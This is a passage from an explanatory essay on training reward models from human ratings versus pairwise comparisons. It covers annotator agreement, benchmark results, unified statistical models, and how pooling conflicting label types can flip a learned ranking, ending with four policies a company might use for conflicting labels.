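Each reward model beat the other when tested with the kind of judgment it was trained on. In direct comparisons, Alpaca-7B's unselected answers won 33.9% of the time. Selecting answers with the model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and selecting them with the model trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings model produced a gain of 5 points and the comparisons model a gain of 4.3.

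A win rate from 553 prompts is uncertain by about four points in either direction, so the ratings model's lead of 0.7 points may be due to chance. The comparison model's lead of 5.9 points is more likely to be real.

Wang and colleagues found something similar on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. On the hardest part of the test, their best model did about as well as a leading rival where people had decided which answer was better, but 11 to 19 points worse where GPT-4 had decided. They suspect that the rival's training data included GPT-4's judgments. A company that wants to know whether comparisons or ratings produce a better assistant has to judge the assistants somehow, and if it uses comparisons or ratings to do so, the same question arises about that judgment. Bansal and colleagues suggest that simple right-or-wrong feedback may work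 better for a mathematical proof, and for such tasks a checker can judge the answers without asking anyone's preference.

### When the same people answer both ways

Wang and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons from the same annotators. Each annotator saw a prompt with two answers and rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. The annotator then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Annotators couldn't call the answers equal, but they could say that neither was valid.

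The strength of annotators' preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two answers' helpfulness ratings. Almost all strong preferences came with a rating gap of three or four points. When two answers had the same rating, annotators still consistently favoured one in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons captured differences too small for the rating scale.

This is much better agreement than Bansal and colleagues found, but the conditions favoured it. An annotator who has just given two answers 4 and 2 is unlikely to then prefer the second. The researchers also kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair, and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.49 before this cleaning and 0.84 after. Removing tied pairs before training raised it to 0.88. The cleaning makes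 the data easier to learn from, but it removes the cases in which people's preferences conflict.

With matching data, the two kinds of reward model did about equally well on RewardBench:

| Reward model | Score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, only which answer was better | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, counting how much better | 92.7 |
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Trained on ratings first, then on comparisons with strength | 93.7 |
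| The same, after a further adjustment | 94.1 |

For the second row, the researchers multiplied the penalty for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, according to how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. Plain picks did worst, and adding the strength of preference nearly closed the gap to ratings. This is again the difference between ordinal and cardinal information, and it suggests that ratings did better because they carried more information, not because of the form of the answer. The differences are small, since one point on this test is about 30 prompts.

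### Putting ratings and comparisons on one scale

Training on one kind of data and then the other combines them only roughly. Fageot and colleagues propose a single model for both. They treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality, whose score θ they estimate along with the other scores. A comparison between A and B depends on *r*(A) − *r*(B), while a rating of A depends on *r*(A) − θ. The imaginary item gives every answer a common reference point, which comparisons alone don't provide.

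The tests used simulated judgments of 100 items with known scores. When a rating and a comparison cost the same and every item mattered equally, ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even mix all recovered the scores about equally well. Mixing helped under other conditions. In one simulation, a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, the best items mattered most, and the program used early ratings to decide which items to compare. With the largest budget, ratings alone or comparisons alone recovered the scores with a weighted correlation of about 0.6, while a mix reached more than 0.9. Any mix that spent at least 10% of the budget on each kind of judgment did about as well.

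*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) addresses the related problem of choosing the best few items from a large pool on a small budget. The method picks each question based on the answers so far, so it can start with cheap thumbs-up ratings and later switch to comparisons among the leading items. It also gives ratings and comparisons separate levels of precision. Goldberger and Rudi cite earlier research in which a single underlying scale fitted both kinds of judgment well, as long as the two could differ in precision. They also tested their method in simulation.

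Both papers assume that every item has one true score, and that ratings and comparisons are noisy measurements of it. Their simulated judges therefore don't show the kind of systematic conflict found between people's choices and their prices for bets. The results are good evidence about how to spend a budget when the two methods differ only by noise, but not about what to do when they disagree systematically.

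### Treating every response as a choice

Work in robotics offers a more ambitious way to combine kinds of feedback. A robot can learn what people want from demonstrations, from comparisons between two movements, or from a person who pushes it away or switches it off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes treating all of these as choices, often implicit ones. For example, someone who switches the robot off has chosen for it to stop rather than carry on.

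To read a response in this way, a program needs a list of the options that the person had and a rule for what each option amounts to. It also needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they pick better options more often but make mistakes:

P(option) = e^(*β* × reward of the option) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all the options).

The number *β* measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero she picks at random, and when it is large she almost always picks the best one. With two options and a *β* of 1, the choice rule is the Bradley–Terry formula, so reward models trained on comparisons are a special case of it.

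The approach depends on knowing what the options were, and a company that reads an angry reply on a social feed as a vote for more such posts is wrong about the options. The rule for what each option stands for can also cause problems. An appendix to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) writes six kinds of feedback in this form. For a rating, the options are the numbers on the scale, and every number stands for the behaviour being rated. All the options then have the same reward, so the formula alone gives the person no reason to answer 5 rather than 2. Some further assumption has to connect the numbers to how good the behaviour was.

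Finally, the approach assumes that one reward lies behind every kind of response, and that people depart from it only through random mistakes. The bets are hard to fit to this assumption, because the woman priced the long shot at $20 and the likely bet at $7 but picked the likely bet. A program could treat her prices as choices, as Bernheim and Rangel's rule allows. Their rule keeps the two kinds of choice separate, though, whereas the program would assign the long shot a much higher reward and count her pick as a random mistake.

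### Pooling choices and prices

Suppose that a program has to learn which of the two bets people prefer, and that people choose the likely bet 74% of the time but price it higher only 34% of the time, roughly as in the experiments on bets. The program treats each choice as one label and each pair of prices as another. It puts all the labels into one pile and fits the Bradley–Terry formula. If prices make up a share *q* of the labels, the share that favour the likely bet is

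0.74 × (1 − *q*) + 0.34 × *q* = 0.74 − 0.40 × *q*.

This falls below one half once *q* is more than 0.6. The table starts from 1,000 choices and adds prices:

| Price labels added | Labels that favour the likely bet | Likely bet's lead in fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 1,500 | 50% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 47% | −0.11 |
| 3,000 | 44% | −0.24 |

The ranking in this example flips because the company collected more of one kind of label, perhaps because it was cheaper, even though nobody changed their mind. The way labels are counted can also flip the ranking. Someone who rates five answers to a prompt gives five numbers, but a program that converts them into comparisons gets ten pairs. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo, enough for nearly 50,000 implied comparisons, and $600 for 46,500 direct comparisons.

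A small change in the data can also have a large effect on behaviour. If the reward model scores the likely bet 0.16 higher than the long shot, a system that always offers the highest-scoring option will offer the likely bet every time. Adding 1,000 more price labels to the training data will make it always offer the long shot.

Ratings and comparisons of chat answers probably conflict much less than this. Ratings mostly agreed with choices even in the experiments on delayed payments, and they agreed closely in the data from Wang and colleagues. The example is more relevant when a company mixes signals that differ more, as OpenAI did when it added users' thumbs-up ratings to its other rewards.

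### Four policies for conflicting labels

A company whose labels conflict can trust one kind, pool them, give each kind its own weight, or keep the conflict on record and ask again. On the two bets, with 1,000 choices and a growing number of prices, the policies lead to these rankings:

| Policy | 1,000 price labels | 2,000 price labels | 3,000 price labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust choices | Likely bet | Likely bet | Likely bet |
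| Trust prices | Long shot | Long shot | Long shot |
| Pool | Likely bet | Long shot | Long shot |
| Separate weights | Likely bet | Likely bet | Long shot |
| Keep the conflict | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

If the company trusts one kind of label, its ranking doesn't depend on how much data of each kind it has. But it needs evidence from outside the labels that this kind is better for the purpose. For the bets, there is some evidence for choices if the purpose is to predict which cash offers people will accept, since choices do that better than prices. For chat answers, the best evidence comes from tasks with a correct result, such as code that can be tested. If comparisons pick out working code more often than ratings do, that is a reason to trust comparisons of code, but a weaker reason to trust comparisons of advice or poems, which can't be checked this way. If users normally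 see one answer at a time, it would also be a mistake to trust comparisons on the grounds that assistants have to win them.

Pooling makes sense when the kinds of label differ only by noise, which the company has to check. It can collect both kinds for the same pairs, from the same people on different days, and see whether the disagreements run about equally in both directions. Wang and colleagues used a similar design, but their annotators gave both answers in one sitting, which inflates agreement. Labels for the two bets would fail this check because the disagreements run almost entirely in one direction.

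Estimating a separate *β* for each kind of response, so that unreliable labels count for less, looks like a compromise for the company. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) supports this with simulations and a study of real people. Estimating *β* from data for each type of feedback improved what the program learned, even when people had systematic biases, and overestimating people's reliability did serious damage. Surprisingly, when people perform a task badly, their comparisons reveal more about what they want than their demonstrations do, although demonstrations usually contain far more information. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) gives this as the reason for teaching robots by comparison, though each comparison carries so little information that the robot has to choose its questions carefully.

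But a weight of this kind measures noise, and the problem with the bets is bias. A *β* of zero or more can pull the predicted share for the higher-ranked bet down to one half, but never below it. A program that ranks the likely bet first can match the 74% of choices exactly, but can do no better on the prices than predict an even split. If it ranks the long shot first, it can match the prices but has to predict an even split for the choices. Which ranking fits better depends on how many labels of each kind there are. With separate weights the ranking still flips, but only when prices reach about 70% of the data instead of 60%.

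A richer model could give an option's features different weights for each kind of response, as Tversky and colleagues did when they gave money one weight in choices and another in stated prices. Such a model fits both sets of answers but produces two rankings, so someone still has to decide which one the system should act on.

Weights of either sort also require information from outside the labels. Goldberger and Rudi point out that doubling every item's quality and halving both precisions leaves every prediction unchanged, so the labels alone can't determine both quality and precision. They fix the scale by assumption and set the precisions from outside quantities, such as how often a comparison agrees with the true order of two items. For chat answers, a company could estimate that rate on prompts with known correct answers, but it would then have to assume that annotators are equally reliable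 on other prompts.

The remaining policy is to keep both rankings, treat the difference between them as uncertainty about what people want, and ask more questions before relying on either. The company then has to keep the conflicting answers in its data. It also has to ask different kinds of questions, because more of the same won't help. The 74% is uncertain by about nine points either way with 100 choices and by about one point with 10,000, but the 40-point gap between choices and prices remains. Goldberger and Rudi found that choosing the next question by how much it reduces uncertainty of any kind unfairly favours ratings, because ratings also reveal how good the items are on average, which doesn't help to rank them.

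A useful new question would give people new information, such as the result of running the code or following the advice. To support this policy, outside evidence has to show that people's later answers are better informed and become consistent across different ways of asking. The company also needs some idea of how much harm a wrong ranking would do, since asking takes people's time and most disagreements about chat answers are too small to be worth asking about.

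Meanwhile, if the system could also offer the woman $9 in cash, that would be the safest of the three options, because it comes first by her choices and second by her prices, while each of the bets comes last by one of the two. A chat assistant can likewise prefer an answer that does fairly well on both ratings and comparisons to one that does best on one measure and badly on the other. That protects against the worst mistakes only if such an answer exists, and it gives up some quality whenever one of the two measures was right.
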